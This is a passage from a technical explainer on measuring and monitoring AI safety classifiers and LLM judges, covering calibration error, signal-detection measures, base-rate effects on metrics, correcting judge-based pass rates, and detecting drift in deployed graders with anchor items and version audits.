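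A random sample of unflagged outputs has to be large to reveal the misses. In the example with one harmful output in 1,000, the classifier misses ten in 100,000, so a reviewer who read 1,000 unflagged outputs would have about a 10% chance of finding one. Searching near known cases is more efficient. The Bluesky study took 336 labeled posts with images and found the most similar unlabeled post for each. A reconstruction of Bluesky's automated system flagged 47 of these similar posts, and annotators judged 36 of the other 289 (12%) harmful, compared with 2% of the unlabeled posts in the random sample.

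In 22 of the 36 misses, a relevant score was above 0.55 but below its cut-off, which was as high as 0.98 for some categories. Lowering the cut-offs would catch more of these posts, but the study does not report how many harmless posts this would also flag. The other 14 scored high only in categories that the system's rules ignored, so changing the cut-offs would not have caught them. This kind of search cannot be used to estimate the overall miss rate, because it finds only misses that resemble posts caught earlier.

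### Why average calibration error can hide a shift

The usual summary of calibration is *expected calibration error*. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of items in each bin. When most items are easy, they dominate the average.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are harmful. A classifier gives 9,800 plainly harmless outputs a probability of harm near zero. It gives the other 200, which are borderline, a probability of 0.5 each, and half of them are harmful, so its calibration error is about zero. After retraining, it gives each borderline output a probability of 0.1. If the cut-off is 0.3, the old version flags all 200 and the new version flags none, so sensitivity falls from 100% to zero. The new probability is 0.4 below the actual rate of harm among the borderline outputs,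 but they make up only 2% of the total, so the calibration error rises only to about 0.008.

Because 1% of the outputs in this sample are harmful, a classifier that gave every output a 1% probability of harm would have no calibration error, even though it could not distinguish harmful outputs from harmless ones. Developers could detect the shift by calculating the error on borderline outputs alone. They would have to select those outputs by a measure such as annotator disagreement rather than the classifier's current score, because borderline outputs no longer have middling scores after the shift.

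### Calibration of guard models

In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 data sets. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for classifying prompts and 11.4% for classifying responses. The models tended to be overconfident. On one test set, several gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90% but were right less often than that.

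Correcting the probabilities afterward helped only partly. Temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant, lowered the average error on responses for eight of the nine models, usually by a few points. Batch calibration, which treats a batch's average probability as bias, sometimes increased the error. On a set of harmful requests, it raised the error of the guard model WildGuard from 6.3% to 30.6%. Liu and colleagues suspect that such failures come from differences in the mix of labels between data sets.

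*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes LLaDA-Guard, a model that hides some words of a text and measures how well it can restore them, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. The difference estimates the log likelihood ratio, without the log prior odds. LLaDA-Guard's average calibration error over seven data sets was 8.75%, compared with 13.84% for the largest Qwen3Guard model and 9.51% for Llama Guard 3. The paper also counts wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence, which an average can hide, and LLaDA-Guard made few of these.

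The average combines very different results. LLaDA-Guard's error was 1.9% on one data set and 16.0% on another, where Llama Guard 3's was 7.1%. LLaDA-Guard wrongly flagged 12% of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito, while Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 5%. LLaDA-Guard also calculates its probabilities as if safe and unsafe texts were equally common, so they need adjusting for the real base rate before they can be used as probabilities of harm in live traffic.

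*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the first few words of a response to estimate the probability that the finished response will be harmful. For each beginning, the researchers had a model write 16 continuations, and they trained ProbGuard to predict the share that turned out harmful. Its average calibration error was 71.9% lower than that of the best of 13 other methods, but many of those methods were built to classify the text already written, not to predict this share.

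The target also came from the verdicts of another model, used as a judge, and not from people. The judge matched the labels in one data set well, flagging 94.4% of harmful responses and 5.8% of safe ones. Three general-purpose models, including GPT-5, flagged between 39% and 49% of the same safe responses. If Huang and colleagues had used one of those models as the judge, ProbGuard could have been equally well calibrated to a much stricter standard.

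### When the model already has a definition

A language model can also classify text using only a written policy, without any examples. But it already has some concept of toxicity, which may differ from the policy's. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) gives the example of telling another player "you are awful at this". This might count as toxic under the rules of an online game, but not under a definition of hate speech, because it does not target a protected group.

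*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), by the same researchers, tested whether a written definition overrides a model's own concept of a category. Nine language models labeled 1,000 items from each of five toxicity data sets, first with only the category's name and then with definitions, examples or both. Adding the correct definition raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. Across all the prompts with added information, the models corrected 34.8% of their initial errors. They corrected about half of the errors made with confidence of 0.6 to 0.7, but only 21% of those made with confidence above 0.9. Some of the uncorrected errors may be mistakes in the data sets' labels. The models tested were older ones, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, and newer models may follow definitions more closely.

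The definitions did change how strict the models were. Substituting a narrow definition of hate speech made the models flag too few items, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and the broadest definitions made them flag too many, by 9 to 13 points. Such a shift matters most when the category is rare. Only 5.8% of the items in one of the data sets were hateful, so flagging 13 points too many would produce more than three times the correct number of flags.

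The models' stated confidence did not reveal the mismatch. It averaged 87.0% without a definition and between 85.0% and 90.6% with one, and was highest with a narrow definition from the wrong data set. A developer who sends only low-confidence verdicts to human reviewers would therefore miss most of the errors caused by a badly chosen definition.

Casanova and colleagues also asked each model to explain the category in its own words and measured how similar the explanation was to the data set's definition. Models with closer explanations tended to be more accurate on that data set, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between data sets. Developers can run this check with little effort before they label anything, though the correlation does not prove that a model's grasp of the concept causes its accuracy.

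A model's standard can be far from that of human annotators. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku rated 1.25 million comments on news articles and called 22.3% of them toxic. It flagged 65.1% of the comments that people had labeled toxic and 18.8% of the others, which implies that people had labeled only about 7.6% of all the comments toxic. About 22% of its flags agreed with the human labels.

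The study also used these ratings with a higher cut-off, set so that the model flagged the same share of comments as people did. This corrects the number of flags in that collection, but keeping that share fixed would make the classifier stricter if toxic comments became rarer.

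## Telling a moved cut-off from a changed sample

When a grader's pass rate rises, the grader may have become more lenient, the policy may have improved, or users may have asked easier questions. Discrimination (d') and the criterion (c) can separate some of these causes. A developer can calculate both measures with only a few hundred human labels.

### Two numbers from four counts

Let "acceptable" be the positive outcome, H the share of acceptable answers that the grader accepts, and F the share of faulty answers that it accepts. The standard formulas, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply to language models, are:

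d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. When a grader starts accepting more of everything, H and F both rise and c falls. Its d' rises only if z(H) rises by more than z(F).

The judge that Ahmad and colleagues showed four marked examples is a good test case because it graded the same 200 NExT-QA answers each time. After mostly-Yes examples, it accepted 106 of the 113 answers that people had accepted (H = 0.938) and 66 of the 87 that people had rejected (F = 0.759). The z values are 1.54 and 0.70, so d' is 0.84 and c is −1.12.

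| Examples marked Yes | Agreement with people | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 68.5% | 0.93 | −0.16 |
| 2 of 4, first set | 59.0% | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| 2 of 4, second set | 65.5% | 0.78 | −0.08 |
| 3 of 4 | 63.5% | 0.84 | −1.12 |

The shift can't be detected from the judge's agreement with people. After mostly-Yes examples, agreement falls between the figures for the two balanced sets, because the judge made 26 to 33 more wrong acceptances but 29 to 35 fewer wrong rejections. The shift is visible in the criterion, c, which on the MSVD-QA answers was −0.91 for the mostly-Yes set and between −0.23 and −0.32 for the other three sets.

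The judge's d' with mostly-Yes examples is about double its d' with the first balanced set but almost the same as its d' with the second, so the doubling is weak evidence that mostly-Yes examples improved discrimination. With 200 answers, and if the two sets of verdicts are treated as independent, the difference in d' from the first set (0.41) has a standard error of about 0.30. The difference in c (1.01) has a standard error of about 0.15. A sample of this size is large enough to detect a large shift in the cut-off but not a moderate change in discrimination.

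Both formulas assume that the scores of acceptable and faulty answers are equally spread out. If they aren't, moving the cut-off can change d' as well. Suppose that in the earlier two-curve example the scores of acceptable answers have 1.5 times the spread of the faulty ones. Lowering the cut-off from 1 to −0.10 then reduces d' from 1.67 to 1.30, although the scores have not changed. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) uses a measure that allows for this:

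d_a = √(2/(1 + r²)) × [r × z(H) − z(F)]

Here r is the spread of the acceptable answers' scores divided by the spread of the faulty answers' scores. (The paper inverts this ratio in its definition, which does not fit its own formula.) In the example, d_a is 1.57 at both cut-offs. To estimate r, a developer needs confidence ratings or scores as well as verdicts, because each confidence level then works as a separate cut-off.

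A negative d' means that a grader tends to rank items in the wrong order. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) often found this when asking language models whether people or AI had written a set of German texts. Moving the cut-off cannot correct the order, because the shift applies equally to both kinds of text.

### Measures that change when the grader does not

The first section gave counts for a judge that caught 75.9% of safety violations and wrongly flagged 14.5% of acceptable outputs. If those two rates stay fixed and only the share of violations changes, most of the usual summary figures change too:

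| Share of outputs that break the rules | 8.3% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 81% | 77% |
| Precision | 32% | 84% | 98% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Accuracy falls because this judge is better at passing acceptable outputs than at catching violations, and there are fewer acceptable outputs to pass. Precision rises because false flags become scarce, and F1 rises with it. *Cohen's kappa* corrects agreement for chance:

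κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In this formula, p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge and the human labels were unrelated. When one outcome dominates, two unrelated raters agree most of the time, so p_e is high and κ tends to be low at both ends of the table.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that the gap between raw agreement and κ for 21 judges averaged 38.6 percentage points on the benchmark MT-Bench, 23.7 on JudgeBench and 10.2 on RewardBench. They attribute the variation to the benchmarks' label distributions, but some of it must have another cause. The judge with the highest κ on MT-Bench agreed with people 84.9% of the time. With two equally common labels, that would give a κ of about 0.70, but they report 0.51. Their raw agreement leaves out ties, which κ probably includes. Either way, a judge's κ on one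 benchmark is a poor guide to its κ on another.

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It doesn't depend on the base rate, and it stays the same if the two outcomes swap names. Collot and colleagues argue for it from what judges are for. If a share x of a model's outputs break the rules, the judge will on average flag a share

y = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

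When two models differ in x by some amount, their flag rates differ by that amount times J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1 (Youden's J, also used in the reward-model section). Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so the judge with the highest balanced accuracy shrinks real differences between models the least. In the first section's comparison, the judge that caught only 47 of 83 violations has higher accuracy and F1, but the other judge has higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%.

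Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. In 75.2% of them, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked models best, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulation drew each judge's rates at random between 0 and 1, so many judges were worse than guessing, and balanced accuracy's advantage could be larger or smaller among realistic candidates.

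Balanced accuracy is no use for detecting a moved cut-off. For the NExT-QA judge it barely changed, from 58.4% with the first balanced set to 59.0% with the mostly-Yes set. Dong and colleagues found the same problem when comparing models on a benchmark that tests when to use a tool. Two models had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool, even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples. Developers can rely on balanced accuracy to choose a judge, but to check whether a judge has changed, they should look at sensitivity and specificity separately, or at d' and c.

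### Judges that accept almost everything

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models as judges of feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Other language models wrote the feedback, and experts had marked each comment from six of those models as valid or invalid. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. The paper calls this pattern *agreeableness*.

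Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge can miss most of them and still have high overall accuracy. A judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones is right 91% of the time on that mix, slightly less often than one that accepts everything, which would be right 92.5% of the time. On an even mix of valid and invalid comments, the first judge would be right only about 60% of the time.

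Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments, the most of any judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. Its accuracy on the actual mix of comments is about 82%, so it looks worse than the more lenient judges. With "valid" as the positive outcome, its d' is about 1.07 and its criterion is −0.45. A judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones has almost the same d', 1.08, but a criterion of −1.21. Most of the difference is in strictness, which suggests that a different cut-off could have made the lenient judges more useful.

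Jain and colleagues tested a voting rule that rejects a comment if at least 4 of the 14 judges reject it. The rule caught 30.9% of invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for a simple majority, and accepted 95.5% of valid ones. They set the threshold of 4 using the human labels, so other tasks would need their own threshold.

Newer and stronger judges are less biased toward accepting answers. On the difficult mathematics in *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5 accepted 94% of correct steps and rejected 79% of wrong ones, while weaker verifiers marked nearly every step correct. A grader can also be biased toward rejecting answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a mathematics reward model that accepted only 2.0% of incorrect answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

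When a developer first tests a judge on mostly valid outputs, agreeableness is hard to distinguish from drift toward the majority, because both make the judge lenient. The models in the Python study may have been lenient from the start. Only a comparison with an earlier version, or with a copy trained on a different mix of examples, would show that a skewed sample was responsible.

### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

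If a judge's error rates are known, a developer can remove their effect from its pass rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that epidemiologists published in 1978:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the same calculation used earlier to recover the base rate of violations from a judge's flags. In Lee and colleagues' example, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, so its observed pass rate is 0.3 plus 0.6 times the true one. A model that is right 50% of the time appears to be right 60% of the time, and one that is right 95% of the time appears to be right 87% of the time. The two errors cancel at a true rate of 75%, so this judge's raw score is too high for models below that rate and too low for models above it. The raw score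 also rises by only 60% of any true improvement.

The corrected rate also needs an interval, because the judge's error rates are estimated from a limited number of human labels. With 100 labeled answers of each kind and an unlimited number of judged ones, a corrected rate of 50% from this judge has a 95% interval of about nine points either way. Halving the interval takes about four times as many labels. When Lee and colleagues corrected six models' win rates on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

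The labels might sometimes be better used to grade the new answers directly. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the correction gives a more precise estimate than human grading with the same number of labels. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be at least about 85%, even in the most favorable case, where half the answers are right. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

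Where the correction does work, a change in the share of correct answers does not bias it. In a simulation, Lee and colleagues kept the true pass rate at 50% and varied the pass rate of the labeled set from 25% to 75%. Their estimate remained unbiased, while three other ways of using the labels were biased whenever the two rates differed. But the formula assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the new answers as on the labeled ones.

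### When the faults get subtler

That assumption is likely to fail as a policy improves, because the faults that remain are harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and then check one another's solutions without reference answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a strong one. The comparison used problems that every model had failed at least once, so the strong model's solutions did not come from a harder set. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same tendency.

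Weak models' solutions often contain contradictions, which makes them easy for a verifier to reject. Strong models tend to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. Zhou and colleagues used another model to check solutions for surface errors and found them less often in stronger solvers' work.

Verifiers reject more correct solutions when questions are harder, because they often work out their own answer for comparison and that answer is more likely to be wrong. Specificity had no consistent relationship with difficulty. If sensitivity falls while specificity holds steady, users may therefore have started asking harder questions.

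In contrast, the earlier paper *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (2024) found no significant difference in how hard it was for other models to check faulty programs from two stronger code models and from two weaker ones. The code models had assigned these programs a high probability, so the selection may have excluded the weaker models' obvious mistakes. The study by Zhou and colleagues covers more models and a wider range of ability, so its result seems safer to plan for, at least in mathematics.

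The change in specificity can make the correction badly wrong. Suppose Qwen2.5-72B accepts 90% of correct solutions from both models, and the weak model is right 50% of the time and the strong one 80%. The verifier will pass 61% of the weak model's solutions and about 89% of the strong one's. With error rates measured on the weak model, the formula correctly gives 50% for the weak model but gives 98% for the strong one, so a true gain of 30 points appears to be 48.

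Even c can wrongly suggest a moved cut-off here. With the same figures, d' falls from 1.75 to 0.33, and c goes from −0.41 to −1.12. By that measure the verifier has become much more lenient, but it has not changed and would give every old solution the same verdict. This happens because c measures the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the average scores of acceptable and faulty outputs. Subtler faults raise the faulty outputs' scores and therefore the midpoint, which leaves an unchanged cut-off further below it. Mostly-Yes examples also gave the NExT-QA judge a c of −1.12, but that experiment used the same answers throughout. A change in c is evidence of a moved cut-off only if both measurements use the same items, or items with equally subtle faults.

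Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that reusing one set of error rates for several models can reverse a comparison. Two judges graded biology answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but in the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, it was 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a shared set of labels widened that gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. The formula divides by J, so a small J turns a slight mismatch in the error rates into a large error in the result.

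Calibrating on each model separately removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. PPI++ did better. It takes the human pass rate on a sample of the model's own answers and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rates on all the answers and on that sample. When the judge is poor, the fraction is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true figure.

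Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, along with the difference in J between models. These figures can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet applying the shared correction still produced a significant gap between two models that were 0.3 points apart.

Jain and colleagues also assumed stable error rates, and their statistical model still predicted the share of valid feedback to within 1.2 percentage points. But five of their six annotated models produced between 92.8% and 95.4% valid comments, so the judges evaluated feedback of similar overall quality. The quality of a policy's outputs can change much more than that during training.

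High agreement with people also doesn't prevent false findings. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated experiments in which researchers test for differences using raw judge scores. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because such a judge's scores have little random noise, so even a slight systematic bias becomes statistically significant.

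A change in the proportion of middling outputs can also look like a change in the grader. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, 2026) compared graders on two biology questions, using a rubric of ten yes-or-no points. The table shows the average number of points per answer that each grader marked differently from an expert on the first question, at each quality level.

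| Points the expert awarded | Second human | Fine-tuned model | GPT-5.2 with ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 1.12 | 2.70 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The second human had no particular trouble with half-right answers, so the difficulty was in the automated graders. Fine-tuning on 669 students' answers reduced this difficulty but did not remove it. If a policy improves from mostly wrong to half right, a grader like GPT-5.2 will make more errors, and they will become rare again if the policy becomes mostly right. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues counted errors without recording their direction, so we cannot tell from their figures whether the graders were too lenient or too harsh on half-right answers.

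### A training experiment that would settle the direction

Researchers could test whether a skewed sample moves a grader's standard, and in which direction, by training several copies of one grader on different mixes of examples and having them all score the same borderline items. Because the test items stay the same, changes in their faults can't explain any difference in the scores.

Three copies would each train on 5,000 labeled answers, with 10% acceptable in the first copy's set, 50% in the second's and 90% in the third's. The test set would contain other answers of the same kind, each with a quality rating averaged over several people. Most of the test answers should be near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable, with some clearly good and clearly bad ones for comparison. Researchers should choose the borderline answers by the human ratings, not by any copy's scores.

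They could then fit a curve for each copy, as Dong and colleagues did when they measured how readily 44 models endorse an action:

P(accept) = σ(a × (q − τ))

Here q is the human-rated quality, a is the slope, and τ is the quality at which the copy accepts half the time. A moved cut-off changes τ, while a loss of discrimination makes the curve flatter. For answers that the balanced copy gives a 0.5 probability of being acceptable, the predictions are:

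| | Copy trained on 10% acceptable | Copy trained on 50% | Copy trained on 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full drift toward the majority | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Drift toward the minority | above 0.50 | 0.50 | below 0.50 |
| No drift | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first row comes from adding or subtracting 2.20 in log-odds. If the slope is 2 log-odds per point on a five-point quality scale, τ would be 1.1 points lower for the 90% copy than for the balanced one and 1.1 points higher for the 10% copy. Theories predict the direction of a drift toward the minority, but none predicts its size.

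The first row has a small precedent. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) gave 500 labeled examples to a network that classifies tabular data, with 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the examples from the rarer class. On the data set shown, the cut-off with the best balanced accuracy was always close to the rarer class's share, as Bayes' theorem predicts. Language models may follow Bayes' theorem less closely. When Laubrock told models the base rate outright, base models moved their log-odds by less than the stated odds implied, and most models further trained as assistants moved them by more.

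Researchers should vary how they create the skew. In one arm, they would select answers by outcome, which should shift even an ideal grader. In the other, every copy would learn from the same 1,000 difficult answers, half of them acceptable, plus 4,000 easy ones. The full set would be 90% acceptable if all the easy answers were good and 10% if they were all bad. An ideal grader would not shift in this arm, so if the 90% copy became stricter, that would be the clearest sign of a counterpart to the human tendency.

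Several other differences between the copies could pass for drift:

- In the outcome arm, the 10% and 90% sets contain only 500 answers of the rarer kind. A further copy trained on 500 of each kind would show how much of any shift comes from scarcity alone.
- If the grader answers "Is this acceptable?", the skew also makes "Yes" more common as a word. Asking "Is this faulty?" for half of the answers of each kind, in training and in testing, keeps the two words equally common. Dong and colleagues found that four of the 16 models they tested with reversed questions seemed reluctant to act mainly because they preferred the word "No".
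- Good and bad answers should come from the same policies, so that writing style does not reveal the outcome.
- People should label everything before the researchers build the sets, and in a mixed order, or the labelers' own standards may shift.
- Each copy should score one answer at a time with a cut-off of 0.5, and nobody should recalibrate it beforehand.

The training and test answers must also be of the same kind. In one of Laubrock's experiments, 2,000 correctly labeled news texts improved a model's judgments of who had written newspaper and textbook passages but reversed its judgments of chat messages.

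The fitted curve also needs some caution. In 9 of the 21 models whose criterion Dong and colleagues could estimate well, the share of Yes answers did not reach one half at any level of evidence, so they estimated τ for those models by extending the curve beyond the data. Reporting the acceptance rate at each quality level avoids relying on the curve alone.

A shift of ten percentage points, from accepting 50% of the borderline answers to accepting 60%, is worth detecting. It corresponds to only 0.41 in log-odds, less than a fifth of the full predicted shift. If each copy scored different answers, researchers would need nearly 400 answers per copy for an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level. Having both copies score the same answers, as Arawjo also recommends, removes much of the noise. About 150 answers are then enough if the copies disagree on 20% of them,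 and about 230 if they disagree on 30%.

Those numbers account only for variation from the choice of test answers. Two copies trained on the same mix will also differ because of their random starting points and training examples. If the acceptance rate varies between copies of the same mix with a standard deviation of five points, detecting a ten-point shift takes five or six copies of each mix. A team that can't train that many would do better to drop the balanced copies and compare only the 10% and 90% mixes, where full drift toward the majority would move an even-odds answer by 80 points.

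## Watching a deployed grader with fixed reference items

Training several copies of a grader on different data mixes can show whether skew shifts its standard. But when the average score from a deployed grader falls, the team using it has to find out whether the grader or something else has changed. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, note that replacing a judge can change the score even when the responses stay the same, and that the judge's accuracy doesn't explain why. They also tested four successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model as judges and found that none was significantly more accurate than the one before.

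Anchor items are a fixed set of human-labeled outputs that the current grader repeatedly rescores. A worse product or harder questions can't affect their scores, so if those scores move by more than random variation, the grader has changed. If live scores fall while anchor scores hold steady, the cause is in the product or its users, but the anchor scores don't show which.

### Betting on the gap to the human label

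Li tested this idea with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, which scored chatbot responses on five qualities, including correctness and verbosity. The anchor set had 200 responses with human ratings. After every five live items, the judge rescored one anchor chosen at random. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and any change started at item 300. Each condition had 60 runs.

For each anchor score, the method takes the gap between the judge's score and the human label, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap needn't be zero. A judge that has always scored 0.1 above the human raters has a usual gap of 0.1, and only departures from that count. The method rescales the gap to lie between 0 and 1:

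g = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2

The baseline, g₀, is the average of g over the whole anchor set at the start of monitoring.

Evidence then accumulates like a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, before each anchor score, that the judge has become more lenient:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(g − g₀)]

The size of the bet, λ, may depend only on earlier scores. With λ = 1, a gap 0.2 above the usual one multiplies the wealth by 1.1, and one 0.2 below it multiplies the wealth by 0.9. If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so no betting strategy increases the wealth on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 in 100, however long the monitoring lasts. If the judge has become more lenient, the wealth tends to grow.

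A second bet tests whether the judge has become stricter, so five qualities require ten bets. The alarm sounds when any bet reaches 100, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 10%.

Because this limit covers the whole run, a team can check the wealth after every score. Li says the common practice is to run a z-test on a rolling window of recent gaps, repeating it at the 5% level with each new observation. Each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. On streams where nothing changed, the z-test raised an alarm 75% of the time and the betting method 3%. A classical detector tuned to avoid false alarms did so, but it caught a real version change in only 8% of runs.

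That version change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised the scores for four of the five qualities by 0.02 to 0.07. The betting method raised an alarm in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 live items, or 100 anchor scores. In two runs the alarm probably came before the change, since Li reports a detection rate of 97% when comparing the method with the other detectors. On a second data set, of summaries, the method detected the same version change in 50 of 60 runs. With only 50 anchors and one anchor score for every 20 live items, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each data set.

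### Attributing an alarm

A separate betting process monitors the live scores for a fall. If only this process raises an alarm, the method attributes it to the system, meaning the product. If the anchor process raises an alarm, the method attributes it to the judge, unless the live alarm came more than a set number of items earlier. This *guard window* gives the slower anchor process time to raise an alarm.

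The switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash was not a proper test of this rule. It raised most scores, and the live monitor reacts only to falling ones, so the method was unlikely to identify the product as the cause. Li therefore also gave the original judge a stricter prompt, which lowered four of the five scores by 0.04 to 0.15. In 60 runs only the judge changed, and in another 60 the product also got worse. With a guard window of 50 items, the method identified the product as the cause in 29 of the 120 runs. With a window of 300, it identified the product in 10 and the judge in the other 110. On the summaries, where the stricter prompt lowered scores more, a window of 300 gave no errors.

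The 110 correct attributions include 53 runs in which the product had also become worse. Li counts "judge" as the right answer there because nobody can trust the live scores until the team has recalibrated the judge. That is reasonable, but attributing a change to the judge doesn't rule out a worse product. In seven of the ten errors, both the judge and the product had changed, so a team that looked for a fault in the product in those runs would have found one.

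A small anchor set can be misleading. In a test with an artificial drop of 0.25 in the judge's scores, 50 anchors, with one scored every twenty live items, revealed the change too slowly, and the method attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. With 200 anchors and one scored every five live items, it never made this error. Each anchor scoring adds a call to the expensive judge, but the whole arrangement still cost about 64% as much as having that judge score everything, because a cheap judge did most of the live scoring.

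### Origin, order and resolution

Li's method tracks the average gap, which can miss much of what an update does. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three ways a new version can differ from the old one.

If the *origin* moves, every item shifts by the same amount on the judge's underlying scale and the ranking stays intact. A skewed sample would cause this kind of change, because it adds a constant to the grader's log-odds. The team can calibrate by converting old scores to the new scale or moving the cut-off. If the *order* changes, some pairs of items swap places. Converting the old scores can't undo this, so the team has to rescore old items with the new judge or keep the old judge. If the judge loses *resolution*, most items get the same score, and the team should withhold the new version.

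Zhang and Yang had old and new versions of three open models score machine-learning research proposals that human reviewers had already assessed. They used 48 of the proposals as anchors: 12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 not chosen for either quality. The table gives shifts in units of standard deviation. Separation is the distance between the average scores of sound and flawed anchors, much like d'.

| Update | Shift on anchors | Shift on other proposals | Separation | Top 30% that changed |
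|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 to 3.92 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 | 59% |

The change in Qwen's scores was mainly a shift in the zero point of its scale. Scores moved in the same direction for weak, middling and strong proposals, and the average shift was about the same on the anchors as on the other proposals. But individual scores moved by very different amounts, so calibrating on 40 anchors reduced the average error in predicting the new scores only from 0.83 to 0.81 points.

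The order changed in Gemma. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones, and these shifts nearly cancel in the average. Calibration raised the predictions' average error from 1.01 points to at least 1.20.

The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, a loss of resolution that a dashboard would have shown only as a rise in the average. The model could still tell the proposals apart, since it wrote specific comments on each and, when asked only to list defects, found more in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores, and the same version scored code reviews without a similar collapse, so a team has to test a new judge with its own prompt and on its own kind of material. The 59% turnover in the top proposals overstates the update's effect, because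 the old version changed 38% of its own selection when it scored the proposals twice.

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls before a new version goes live. It first checks for lost resolution, which means that one score accounts for more than half of the total or that the separation is below 0.30. It then checks whether the old and new versions' rankings agree less with each other than each version's rankings agree across two runs. Lastly, it checks whether the versions disagree on pass or fail for more than 10% of anchors, in which case calibration is needed.

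They chose these thresholds after seeing some of the data, then tried the audit on two new pairs of models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and DeepSeek's larger model was 0.42 more lenient than its smaller one. In both cases the audit found no loss of resolution, and its recommendation was to calibrate. For the GPT pair, calibrating on the anchors reduced pass/fail disagreement on other proposals from 33% to 19%.

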